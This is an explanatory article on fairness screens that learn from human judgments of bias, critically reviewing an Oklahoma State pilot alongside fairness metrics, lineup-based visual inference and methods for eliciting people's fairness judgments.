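# Fairness Screening by Models Trained on Human Judgments of Bias: Promises and Risks

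## What is a fairness screen trained on human judgments?

A fairness screen is a program that flags datasets or automated decisions for closer review because they may treat some group of people unfairly. Most screens compute a formula, but a perception-trained screen relies on people's opinions. Researchers ask many people whether examples look biased, train a model to predict their answers, and run it on new examples. The idea belongs to algorithmic fairness, the branch of computer science that studies discrimination by automated systems. It is recent, and very few people have built such a screen, so most of the evidence about it comes from related research.

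An employer might have a model that ranks job applicants and a salary table with columns for age, sex, experience and department, but no reliable record of race. Someone in the personnel office suspects that pay or hiring is unfair to somebody but doesn't know where to look. Five age bands, four experience bands and ten departments make 200 data slices (parts of a dataset examined on their own, such as older employees with long experience), and any of them could hold a gap between men and women. A computer can calculate all 200 gaps in a second, but deciding which of them mean anything takes far longer. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about ten slices would look suspicious by chance alone, and the office has no time to investigate each one.

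*Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment* (Tupakula and Shamsuddin, 2025) proposes a way to shorten the list. The two computer scientists at Oklahoma State University took inspiration from reCAPTCHA, the web test that had people label images and decipher scanned books.

The first step is to collect judgments. The two researchers cut a dataset into slices, draw the groups in each slice as colored dots, and ask raters, who need no training in statistics, a yes-or-no question about whether the groups look different. The second step is to label the slices and train a model on them. A slice is labeled "biased" if most raters saw a difference and a statistical test also finds one. The model, an ordinary classifier such as a decision tree, receives a numerical description of each slice (each group's average and spread, some measurements of the plot)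 and learns to output "bias" or "no bias". The third step is to run the trained model on slices that no rater has seen and send whatever it flags for review. A flag might alert an engineer or delay the release of a hiring model. So far the researchers have reported only a small feasibility pilot.

### A screen is not an audit

A screen produces a queue of cases, while an audit examines a particular system and reaches a finding that somebody signs and others can dispute. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), describes this audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". An auditor does not qualify if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop the tool, or have a material financial interest in either company.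 A perception-trained screen that an employer runs on its own data would fall far short of this standard. Its inventors, Tupakula and Shamsuddin, offer it as a cheap early signal and "not as a replacement for formal fairness metrics".

The distinction matters most in practice when the screen is wrong. Flagging a harmless slice wastes a reviewer's afternoon, but if the screen passes a harmful one, nobody reviews it, and the employer may well take the lack of a flag to mean that the slice is harmless.

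### Selection rates, ratios and the trouble with choosing one

A perception-trained screen would supplement fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare how a system treats groups or how it treats similar individuals. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the hiring model selects 40 of the men and 25 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the model selects, so the rate is 0.40 for men and 0.25 for women.

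Demographic parity holds when the model selects people at the same rate in every group. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every a, where Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects the person and A is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which the law usually forbids discrimination. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measures the departure from parity as the highest selection rate minus the lowest, here 0.15.

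The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, whereas Tomar subtracts rates. For the women, it is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. The customary threshold is 0.8, which comes from 1978 guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission still had in force in the 2024 edition (EEOC, 2024). Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact". This threshold may not remain customary. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, a description that fits the 1978 text.

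Acceptable impact ratios for women and for each race do not guarantee an acceptable ratio for every combination of sex and race. New York City's *Bias Audit* rule gives a sample calculation in which women have a ratio of 0.979 and every racial group has a ratio of at least 0.84, but Native American and Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789. Only 17 of the roughly 2,600 applicants are in that group, too few to prove much, but the pattern is familiar. Tomar describes how a model can pass an audit on each attribute separately and still harm a subgroup. Researchers call this failure fairness gerrymandering, and it is a good reason to check many subgroups.

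Equal opportunity is a different standard, because it compares only the people who qualify for the job. It holds when the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the same in every group, with Y = 1 meaning that the person is in fact qualified. To apply it to the example one needs to know how many applicants were qualified. Say that 50 of the men were, and 30 of the women:

| | Men | Women |
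|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Selected | 40 | 25 |
| Qualified and selected | 35 | 21 |
| Selection rate | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A qualified woman now has the same chance of being selected as a qualified man, so the model satisfies equal opportunity, but its impact ratio is still 0.625. The gap remains because the two groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group that is qualified. A model that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would choose 50 men and 30 women, giving an impact ratio of 0.60, slightly worse than the current model's.

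In general, suppose a group has base rate b, and the model selects a share t of its qualified members (the true positive rate) and a share f of its unqualified members. The group's selection rate is then tb + f(1 − b). If t and f are the same for men and women, the gap in selection rates is (t − f) multiplied by the difference in base rates. That product is zero only when the base rates match or when t = f, which means the model cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones. An employer could still equalize the selection rates by taking 15 more unqualified women. This would preserve equal opportunity, but 27% of unqualified women would then be accepted, compared with 10% of unqualified men.

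None of this settles which standard is right. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review of 39 studies, note that the literature contains more than 20 formal definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible with one another. The base rates are also suspect, because if past managers underrated women, the figure of 30 qualified women reflects that bias.

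### The case for asking people

The plainest argument for such a screen is that it costs less than human review. In *How Do Algorithmic Fairness Metrics Align with Human Judgement?*, a related project at ETH Zürich, Constantin, Dück and colleagues had laypeople use interactive charts to rate the fairness of eight prediction models. Each volunteer made 32 judgments, rating every model for sex and for race, once from its predictions and once from its accuracy. All the volunteers said they could not have managed without the tutorials. No company could put all its data before such a panel every month, but a model trained on the panel's judgments could review it for almost nothing. The model would save little over fairness formulas, which also cost almost nothing if the records they need exist.

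Most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, Tomar writes, because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the files are inconsistent. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) add legal causes in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*. European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, and US rules require many lenders to treat applicants fairly without asking their race. Some job applicants withhold their sex for fear of discrimination when they apply to a field dominated by the other sex. Employers cannot always infer the missing data, since DCWP bars inferred race or sex from New York's audits. American records may become even less complete. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports on race and sex that larger employers have filed since 1966, as Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves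 to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*.

Tupakula and Shamsuddin claim that their screen can work without sensitive attributes, but the argument is weaker than it sounds. To plot two groups of dots, someone has to know which group each person belongs to. An employer with no record of race can plot men against women or old against young, but not Black employees against white ones, and no rater or model can see a gap that the plot leaves out. The screen might catch a racial disparity indirectly if race correlates closely with department or another column in the table. But Wang and colleagues warn that a proxy only weakly correlated with the real attribute leads an analyst to underestimate or overestimate the bias. The method does let the employer avoid choosing a formula in advance.

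Human judgments can help people choose among conflicting fairness metrics, a choice engineers have no special authority to make. Constantin and colleagues argue that human feedback should drive at least this choice. In their study, they ranked eight models from fairest to least fair, once by each rater's scores and once by each metric, and measured the agreement between the rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Agreement with the raters' rankings was 0.71 for race and 0.43 for sex when the models were ranked by demographic parity, and ranged from −0.30 to 0.20 for the five other metrics. However, there were only six raters, all white men, and the researchers say that is too few to support conclusions. Learning from people also still involves choosing a standard, because whoever builds the screen decides whom to ask and what to ask them, and those decisions are harder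 to spot than a formula.

The last argument concerns trust. People who find a decision unfair may not care that it passed an audit, particularly if the audit used a definition of fairness that they reject. Starke and colleagues review research that gives this some support. In studies of hiring, people who perceived an algorithm as unfair were less inclined to pursue the job, and one study also found them more likely to sue. The findings on trust itself are mixed. One group of researchers found no correlation between trust and perceived fairness, while another found in several studies that perceived fairness raised trust in an algorithm's recommendations. These studies measured reactions to decisions, not to audits, so it is only a plausible guess that an audit that ignored people's sense of fairness would meet the same resistance.

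### Three things a screen might predict

"Biased" is an ambiguous label, and a model that has learned to apply it could be predicting any of three things.

One possible target for a fairness screen is perceived unfairness. A screen with this target is right whenever most people, shown the slice of data, would object to it, even if they are mistaken about the facts. Another possible target is a statistical disparity, a difference between groups that is larger than chance would produce, which does not depend on opinion. Raters may overlook a small but persistent pay gap, or mistake random variation among a few salaries for a gap. The most ambitious target is wrongful or unlawful treatment, which depends on reasons and alternatives that a salary table seldom contains.

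Under American employment law, a disparity alone does not establish wrongdoing. The guidelines in EEOC treat a selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance. A gap smaller than the four-fifths rule describes can still amount to adverse impact, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. An employer with the example's ratio of 0.625 would therefore be under pressure to justify its model, but the ratio would not settle whether the employer had discriminated. An employer can also treat applicants wrongly without producing a disparity. If it selects 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women but requires a degree only from the women, it has an impact ratio of 1 and still treats the women wrongly.

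The Oklahoma State scheme mixes these targets. Raters judge whether red and blue dots look different, a test of averages confirms or rejects their impression, and the result is added to the training data as "bias". A model trained on these labels could learn to find pay differences that are both visible and statistically significant. The labels don't record whether anyone objects to those differences or whether the employer had a good reason for them.

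## What did a pilot of such a screen show?

Tupakula and Shamsuddin have reported results only for the first half of their scheme, collecting judgments. They showed colored dots to a small group of people, ran statistical tests on four slices of a salary dataset, and concluded that the idea deserves a larger trial. The second half is a model that imitates the raters. They write that they tried decision trees and support vector machines (classifiers that draw a boundary between two kinds of example) for this model, but they give no results.

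### A game of Spot the Difference

The raters were university students and colleagues from various fields. They registered on a website, where they could set the number of plots and the size of the groups. They then looked at scatter plots of red and blue dots, thinking they were playing "Spot the Difference". Tupakula and Shamsuddin left out axis labels, units and numbers so that raters would not rely on their beliefs about who earns what.

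Raters answered yes-or-no questions about each plot. On one screen, they judged whether red and blue are different, whether they are "visually different", and whether their spacing is different. In other versions, they judged whether the groups look similar or whether they noticed a difference. These questions are descriptive. None of the published wordings contains the word "fair" or "bias", or a normative question about whether what the plot shows is acceptable.

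The next step is a two-sample t-test, which divides the gap between two groups' average salaries by how much such a gap typically varies by chance. The result gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the true averages were equal. A p-value below 0.05 confirms the raters' majority verdict. The paper doesn't specify how large the majority must be, giving the cutoff only as "X%".

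It is also unclear whether the raters and the t-tests compared the same groups. The paper's example of a red and blue pair compares older, experienced employees with younger, inexperienced ones, while the t-tests compare men with women within a single slice. If the colors stood for age and experience, the raters' answers were not about the gap between men and women.

In the paper's brief report of the pilot, raters flagged a plot more often when the dots were lopsided or clumped. Their answers were "highly consistent" between people and on repeat viewings, although the paper later warns that subjective impressions can be inconsistent. They often flagged the slice of older employees with long experience, the only slice with a significant t-test result.

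Raters were also more inclined to report a difference when asked whether they noticed one than when asked whether the groups looked similar. This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by wording or presentation while the facts stay the same. People who tend to say yes to whatever a questionnaire asks would produce this pattern, because they would agree both that the groups differ and that they look similar, but the pilot can't establish whether this was the cause. The researchers say in one place that they varied the wording systematically, and in another that they did not systematically counterbalance or randomize it. Controlled experiments on wording in other studies provide better evidence.

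### The missing rates

Tupakula and Shamsuddin do not say how many people took part, what share flagged each plot, or how often two raters agreed. Without the flag rates, readers cannot tell whether the raters picked out the significant slice or flagged most of what they saw. They also omit the imitating model's sensitivity (the share of biased cases it flags) and specificity (the share of unbiased cases it passes).

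A much larger experiment on a similar task did measure such rates. Fisher, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial in a massive online open course*, asked 2,039 statistics students to judge by eye whether the relationship in a scatter plot was statistically significant. Although the students had studied p-values, they recognized only 47.4% of the significant relationships and 74.6% of the non-significant ones on standard plots of 100 points. The significant plots had p-values of about 0.024, so the evidence in them was slightly stronger than in the pilot's one significant slice. With 200 points, the students called a relationship significant about as often when it wasn't as when it was. Finding a trend in a single cloud of dots may be harder than comparing two colors, so these percentages may not apply to the pilot.

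Taking a majority vote would not correct the raters' errors. If each rater independently has a 47.4% chance of spotting a pattern, a majority of 101 raters will spot it only about 30% of the time, because each rater is more likely to miss it than to spot it. Real plots vary in difficulty, so a crowd would do well on some and badly on others. The pilot's report needed to include how well its own raters did.

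### The salary tables

Only one of the four t-tests was significant, the one for older employees with long experience (p = 0.036). Tupakula and Shamsuddin treat it as confirmation of what the raters saw. But even if men and women had the same true average in every slice, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 in four tests would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0125. The result is not significant at that threshold.

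An employer deciding where to look first could reasonably skip the correction, since a false alarm would only waste some reviewing time. The correction matters here because the test is meant to show that the raters are reliable. If they had picked one of the four slices at random, they would have picked the significant one a quarter of the time. The paper also refers to "several" flagged cases that matched significant differences, but its table contains only one.

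A worse problem with that table is that all eight of its average salaries, for men and women in each slice, reappear in the next table as prediction errors, identical to the second decimal place. The second table reports a separate check, in which the researchers trained one model to predict salaries from men's records and another from women's, then tested each on both sexes. For example, 12,583.10 is listed as both the average salary of older, experienced men and the male-trained model's error when predicting those men's salaries.

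At least one table must be mislabeled, probably the first. If the figures were salaries, older men with long experience would earn less than young men with little, and women would earn more than men in every slice. The second table's label, mean squared error, is also doubtful. The square root of 12,583 is 112, so if the salaries are annual and in dollars, the models typically missed by about $112, which is remarkably accurate for predicting pay. The figures may be typical errors in dollars that were never squared. The p-values could still be right, but the true averages are missing, so a reader cannot tell whether men or women earned more in the one slice with a significant gap.

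Taken as errors, the figures don't support the text either. Tupakula and Shamsuddin write that the loss of accuracy on the opposite sex was "especially pronounced" for older employees with long experience. The loss can be computed from their table as the percentage by which each model's error rises when it moves from its own sex to the other:

| Slice | p-value | Male-trained model, tested on women | Female-trained model, tested on men |
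|---|---|---|---|
| Older, long experience | 0.036 | +21.0% | +0.3% |
| Older, short experience | 0.329 | +5.2% | +12.0% |
| Younger, long experience | 0.110 | +22.7% | +6.8% |
| Younger, short experience | 0.288 | +5.5% | +4.3% |

Younger employees with long experience show a larger loss than the flagged slice in both columns. For female-trained models, the flagged slice has the smallest loss of the four slices. One other comparison is more favorable to the researchers. When both models are tested on the same women, the male-trained model's error is higher than the female-trained model's by 22% in the flagged slice and by 15% among younger employees with long experience. On the men in the flagged slice, however, the female-trained model is very slightly more accurate than the male-trained one.

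A uniform pay gap, the kind that a t-test on averages is meant to detect, probably did not cause this lopsidedness. If women earned a fixed amount less than comparable men, a model trained on men would overestimate women's pay, and a model trained on women would underestimate men's pay by the same amount. Both models' errors should then rise, but in the flagged slice only one did.

### A label with two conditions

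Better data would fix most of these faults, but not a flaw in the labeling rule. The label "biased" requires both a significant t-test and a majority of raters, so the raters can remove slices that the t-test flags but can't add any that it misses.

How many they remove depends on the size of the dataset. Let d be the gap between two groups' average salaries divided by the standard deviation of salaries within a group. For two groups of n people each, the t statistic is d × √(n/2), and the result is significant when t exceeds about 2. That requires a d of about 0.64 with 20 people in each group, but only 0.09 with 1,000. A rater looking at an unlabeled plot can roughly see d from how far apart the clouds of points are relative to their width, but has little sense of how n affects the p-value.

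People also disagree about how large d must be before it matters. Beribisky, Davidson and Cribbie (2019), in *Exploring perceptions of meaningfulness in visual representations of bivariate relationships*, showed people pairs of overlapping histograms with d between 0 and 2 and asked whether the difference was "meaningful". The answers varied widely, and people with statistical training set a different threshold from those without. Beribisky and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Rusticus and Eva, in which participants compared medical training sites on bar graphs. Half the participants judged the sites to be different once d reached about 0.5.

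Suppose the raters in a fairness screen have that same threshold, and the company employs 1,000 men and 1,000 women. They would remove every statistically significant gap with d between 0.09 and 0.5. Some of those deletions would be welcome, because trivial gaps become significant in a large dataset and nobody wants to review them all. This is the strongest argument for keeping people in the procedure. But if salaries within each group have a standard deviation of $15,000, a d of 0.4 is a gap of $6,000 a year, and the model would learn to label it "no bias".

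The rule also ignores patterns that raters might notice but the t-test can't detect. If every man in a department earns about $50,000, while half the women earn $30,000 and half earn $70,000, the averages are equal and the t-test finds no significant difference. Anyone looking at the plot would see the women's dots in two clumps and might ask why, but the slice can't be labeled "biased" without a significant test result.

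The t-test, the plots and the trained model all need each person's sex. The model needs it because its listed inputs include each group's average and variance. The t statistic is calculated from those values and the group sizes, so a decision tree trained on them could learn an approximation of a formula that spreadsheet programs already include.

Tupakula and Shamsuddin acknowledge much of this, saying that the pool of raters was small and not diverse, that they could not isolate which visual features drove the answers, and that larger controlled trials must come before anyone relies on the method. They defend perception as only a low-effort early signal that points to deeper analysis, but the deeper analysis in the pilot also took little effort. It consisted of four t-tests and some standard salary-prediction models, which need only a computer and the data, while finding raters and showing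 them plots took a website and a group of volunteers. Human raters would be worth the effort where no ready-made test exists, or where the question is whether a gap is acceptable, but the pilot tried neither case.

### Hiding the real plot among decoys

Agreement between the crowd and the t-test would be weak evidence even with clean tables, because both respond to the same chance differences in the data. If none of the 200 slices in the earlier example has a real gap, about ten will still have p-values below 0.05. If raters flag the 20 plots with the widest separation, most of those ten will be among them, so roughly half the flagged slices will be statistically significant even though none has a real gap. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, object to this practice of "confirming" a pattern seen in a plot with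 a two-sample test tailored to it afterwards.

Their alternative is the lineup, named after the police procedure. An administrator generates 19 decoy plots in which any pattern is accidental, places the plot of the real data at random among them, and asks a viewer who hasn't seen it before to choose the plot that looks most different. If the real data contain no pattern beyond chance, the viewer will choose the real plot one time in 20, so the false-alarm rate is known in advance to be 5%.

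Decoys would be easy to make for the salary data. Each of the 19 decoys would show the older employees with long experience at their actual salaries, but with the labels "man" and "woman" randomly shuffled among them. The rater would then see the real plot mixed in with the decoys and pick the one of the 20 where red and blue differ most. A tendency to say yes gives no advantage, because the rater has to choose one plot. Buja and colleagues warn that instructions affect which plot people choose, so careless wording can still distort the result.

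Buja and colleagues try something close to this on the wages of male high-school dropouts, with one curve per racial group showing how pay rises with experience, and decoys made by shuffling the men's race labels. In the real plot, one group's curve flattens after about six years of work and never catches up. Between six and ten years of experience, the curve for Black workers dips below the range that chance would explain, according to a supplementary calculation with many shuffles. But the curves also spread apart at the far right of almost every plot, decoys included, because few men had worked that long. Buja and colleagues suspect that this spread will mislead many readers into picking a decoy. Without the decoys, those readers would have reported the spread as a finding. They also ask whether it would be better to hide the word "race" and number the groups, much as the Oklahoma State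 pilot did with its colors.

Using several viewers can make the test stronger. If K people look at the lineup and k of them choose the real plot, the p-value is the probability of k or more successes in K tries with a 1-in-20 chance each. If three of five people choose it, the p-value is about 0.001. This calculation treats the viewers as independent, which overstates the evidence when they all see the same chance patterns in the same data.

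A companion procedure, the "Rorschach", measures each viewer's false-alarm rate directly by showing them decoys and counting how often they report a pattern. The pilot could have included it with almost no extra effort by mixing some shuffled plots into the game.

In an experiment on simulated data, Majumder, Hofmann and Cook's *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (2013) found that lineups performed comparably with conventional tests. Lineups did better when contaminated data broke the tests' assumptions and, to the researchers' surprise, when the effect was large. The guarantee depends on the decoys. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) points out that someone has to choose how to generate them, and that a naive choice makes the real plot stand out for uninteresting reasons. There is also little point in using a lineup when a standard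 test will do, according to *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014), so a difference in average pay doesn't call for one.

### Programs that read plots

A lineup requires people to look at 20 plots for every question, so it is even less suited to checking hundreds of slices than the pilot's single plots. Statisticians have automated the lineup for one kind of plot, the residual plot, which shows a regression's errors with one dot per case. If the regression suits the data, the dots form a shapeless band, while a curve or a fan suggests a problem.

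Li, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, trained an image-recognition network to grade residual plots. They decided against using people's answers as labels because past experiments differed too much in their settings and provided too little relevant data. Instead, they simulated 80,000 training plots with known faults so that they could calculate the right answer for each. The network was trained to estimate D = log(1 + D_KL), where D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the actual distribution of the errors is from the one a correct regression would produce. D is zero when the regression is correct and was between 0 and about 7 in most training plots. On new simulated plots, the network's estimate was off by about 0.43 on average.

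The network gives even harmless plots a score above zero, so Li and colleagues generate decoys and score those too. They reject the regression only if the real plot scores higher than all 19 decoys or falls in the top 5% of a larger set. The software for this method, described in Li, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi*, uses 100 decoys by default. In one of its examples, the dots form a fan because there are few cases at one end of the scale. An analyst might well take the fan for a fault, but a quarter of the decoys score at least as high as the real plot, so the regression passes.

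Li and colleagues also ran the network on 1,116 lineups that people had already judged. For uneven spread, its results matched the human viewers' 68% of the time and conventional tests' 86% of the time. For curvature, the figures were 67% and 80%. The network was more sensitive to small faults than people were, but less sensitive than the conventional tests. It had been trained on calculated answers, and its closer match to the conventional tests is fine for checking regressions but a failure if the aim is to imitate human raters.

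A pay screen could copy this design. Its builders would simulate salary tables with gaps of known size, train a model to estimate the gap from a plot, and compare each real slice of data with shuffled copies. They would still need to know everyone's sex, but they would know the false-alarm rate and wouldn't need a crowd.

Models can also imitate what people see in a scatter plot. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) describes two systems, ScatterNet and ClustMe, that model human judgments of similarity and clustering. *Automatic Scatterplot Design Optimization for Clustering Identification* (2022) reports that ClustMe reproduced people's decisions about clusters well. So the unreported half of the Oklahoma State scheme is plausible, though the pilot offers no evidence for it.

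Predicting what people see in a plot may not require human labels. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduced scatter plots to about 1,000 statistics of the kind that early stages of human vision are thought to compute. They then trained a linear classifier to tell which of two plots had the stronger correlation, using the true correlations rather than human answers. The classifier needed about the same difference between two plots as people do, at all six levels tested, and like people it could detect smaller differences as the correlations grew stronger. It matched the average viewer but not the variation between viewers. If that result extends to gaps between groups, an employer has little reason to pay a crowd to say whether red and blue look different. The money would be better spent asking people whether a gap is fair, which can't be calculated from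 the dots.

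## How can a model learn what people call unfair?

A screen that predicts whether people would call a pay gap unfair has to learn from their answers. Researchers have tried four approaches: predicting a person's verdict from the reasons behind it, inferring the private standard someone uses to judge a system, learning which pairs of people deserve the same treatment, and modeling one person's opinions closely enough for that person to audit a whole system. Each approach supplies a part that the screen would need. Much of the work uses COMPAS as a test case, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime.

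### Predicting a verdict from its reasons

The COMPAS questionnaire covers defendants' current charges, drug use, school grades, friends' arrests and much else. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how fair it is to use each of ten such kinds of information in bail decisions. Respondents also rated each kind on eight properties: whether it is relevant, reliable and private, whether defendants can choose to change it, whether it could cause them to breach their bail, whether using it could start a vicious cycle or harm legally protected groups, and whether membership of such a group could cause it.

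A logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) predicted each person's verdict from that person's eight ratings. The researchers reduced the verdicts to fair or unfair, counting neutral answers as fair. They trained the model on half of the responses and tested it on the other half. It was right 88.2% of the time for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 87.2% of the time for a panel that resembled the US population. Always answering "fair" would have been right for 57% of the Mechanical Turk verdicts. Most errors came from the middle of the scale. The model misclassified about a third of the neutral and mildly unfair verdicts, but 6% of those at the unfair extreme and 1% of those at the fair extreme.

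A single set of weights fit most respondents, and relevance mattered most. Each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, while no other property changed the odds by more than 30% per point. The two properties closest to discrimination (harm to protected groups, and being a product of group membership) had no statistically significant effect. Most of the Mechanical Turk workers objected to five of the ten kinds of information, none of which was race or sex, and 71% objected to school records. They seem largely to have meant "irrelevant" by "unfair", so a screen trained on their verdicts might flag irrelevant data more readily than discriminatory data.

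The model also can't judge anything on its own, because its inputs are human ratings. To predict whether people would accept commuting distance as a hiring criterion, an employer would first have to ask them eight other questions about it. It would be easier to ask them directly whether they accept it. The test responses covered the same ten kinds of information as the training responses, so the 88% doesn't show that the weights would work for other kinds.

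Grgić-Hlača and colleagues hope that data could eventually determine some of the properties, such as whether a feature causes the outcome, so that people would only have to weigh them. A screen could then run without new ratings. But respondents disagreed most about these causal questions, so the screen would predict what people would say if they all accepted the data, which may differ a good deal from what they actually say.

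### Inferring an auditor's private standard

Telukunta and Nadendla (2022), in *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback*, ask less of the rater. Their latent assessment model assumes that an auditor looking at a case has a private answer in mind, and calls the system's output unfair if it strays too far from that answer. Let x be an applicant's record, g(x) the system's score, and f(x) the score that the auditor privately thinks right. The auditor objects when

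d(g(x), f(x)) ≥ ε,

where d is the distance between two scores and ε is the auditor's tolerance. With ε = 0.05 and a private score of 0.70, the auditor accepts a system score of 0.74 and objects to 0.80. The inputs for training are the records, the system's scores and the auditor's objections, and the target is f. A model that has learned f can generate objections to cases the auditor never saw.

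Objections about one person at a time may seem to have little to do with comparisons between people, but there is a connection. Individual fairness, a standard that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Telukunta and Nadendla call a scoring rule (κ, δ)-individually fair if any two people within distance κ of each other receive scores no more than δ apart. Suppose that the auditor's private scores meet this standard, and that the auditor would not object to any of the system's scores. Take two similar applicants, x₁ and x₂. One can get from g(x₁) to g(x₂) by way of the auditor's two scores, and by the triangle inequality the direct distance is no longer than this detour:

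d(g(x₁), g(x₂)) ≤ d(g(x₁), f(x₁)) + d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) + d(f(x₂), g(x₂)) < ε + δ + ε

The system is therefore (κ, 2ε + δ)-individually fair. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, its scores for two similar applicants must differ by less than 0.20. The researchers derive similar bounds for demographic parity and equal opportunity by also assuming that a small change in scores changes the groups' rates at most proportionately.

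The guarantee is only as good as the auditor. Suppose that the two applicants are a man and a woman with nearly identical records:

| | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair auditor's private scores | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| A system this auditor accepts | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Biased auditor's private scores | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| A system this auditor accepts | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Neither auditor objects, since every system score is within 0.05 of the private one. If the biased auditor doesn't object, the system must be biased too. By the same inequality, if the auditor's scores for two similar people are 0.35 apart, any system the auditor accepts must score them more than 0.35 − 2ε = 0.25 apart. A screen that imitated this auditor would approve such a system and flag a fairer one.

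Many automated decisions are yes or no, and for these the theorem is almost trivial. Two verdicts are either the same (distance 0) or opposite (distance 1), so with a tolerance of 0.05, or any other tolerance up to 1, the auditor objects to every disagreement. If the auditor never objects, the auditor and the system must agree about every person. The theorem then shows only that a system is fair if it makes exactly the same decisions as a fair judge.

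Telukunta and Nadendla tested their approach on yes-or-no answers from an earlier experiment by Dressel and Farid, in which 400 crowd workers each read 50 short descriptions of COMPAS defendants and predicted whether each person would reoffend within two years. Logistic regression predicted the answers of 249 workers with more than 80% accuracy, and did better than decision trees or support vector machines. This is encouraging for imitating individuals, but the comparison doesn't include a baseline that always gives the same answer. A model that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate for a worker who said "no" to four defendants in five.

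The more serious problem is that the workers never said whether anything was fair. Telukunta and Nadendla treated each worker's prediction about a defendant as the private answer f(x). With yes-or-no outputs, it is easy to infer a private answer from an objection, since it must be the opposite of the system's, but only if people object for the reason assumed in the model. The experiment couldn't test that assumption because nobody in it objected to anything.

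The same data also cast doubt on the proof's main premise, that the auditor is consistent. When the researchers grouped similar defendants, none of the 400 workers gave consistent answers within every group, though most did in 80–90% of the groups. The groups may have been too broad. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers treat defendants aged 25 to 45 with one to three prior offenses as alike, but a worker might reasonably distinguish a 26-year-old with three offenses from a 44-year-old with one.

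### Learning who deserves the same treatment

Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, so it can't be applied until somebody decides who is similar to whom. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) asked people directly. A rater sees two individuals and chooses how a fair system should treat them: the same, the first at least as well as the second, the second at least as well as the first, or with no restriction. The answers become constraints, and an algorithm searches for the most accurate predictor that satisfies them.

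A tolerance γ sets how strictly the constraints apply. Suppose a rater says that Ann deserves at least as good a chance of a loan as Bob, but the system approves people like Bob 80% of the time and people like Ann 50% of the time. The difference is 0.3, so with γ = 0.1 it exceeds the permitted difference by 0.2. The algorithm alternates between raising the penalty on pairs whose treatment breaks a constraint and picking the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties. Repeating these steps leads to a near-optimal compromise.

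Jung and colleagues showed 43 undergraduates 50 pairs of COMPAS defendants each and asked only whether the two in each pair should receive equal treatment. The students produced 1,432 constraints. Some students' constraints reduced accuracy very little, while others' were so strict that the algorithm could do no better than mix its best predictor with random guesses. The number of constraints explained only part of this difference. Among students who set about 16, the resulting error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points at γ = 0.3. The researchers estimate that roughly a quarter of the pooled constraints caused all the difficulty. They measured these results on the same data they used for fitting, and they point out that students are not the people whom COMPAS affects.

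An auditor could apply such constraints to an existing system without retraining it, by checking whether its scores for each equated pair are within γ of each other. This would screen only the pairs that raters had seen. Screening other pairs requires a model that predicts which ones people would equate. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) trained such a model in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, for use with toxicity classifiers, which pick out abusive comments for moderators. They generated versions of online comments that mention a different demographic group, and asked crowd workers whether a fair classifier must treat the two versions alike. Usually it must, but not when the change turns a harmless comment into an insult, as when a complaint that a film is "old" becomes a complaint that it is "gay".

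The model used BERT, an early language model, and learned from 5,490 labeled pairs. The researchers chose the first batch at random, then saved labor by asking about the pairs on which the current model was least certain. They tested it on 500 new pairs, taking the majority view of five annotators as the right answer. The best version had a balanced accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on pairs that require equal treatment and its accuracy on pairs that don't.

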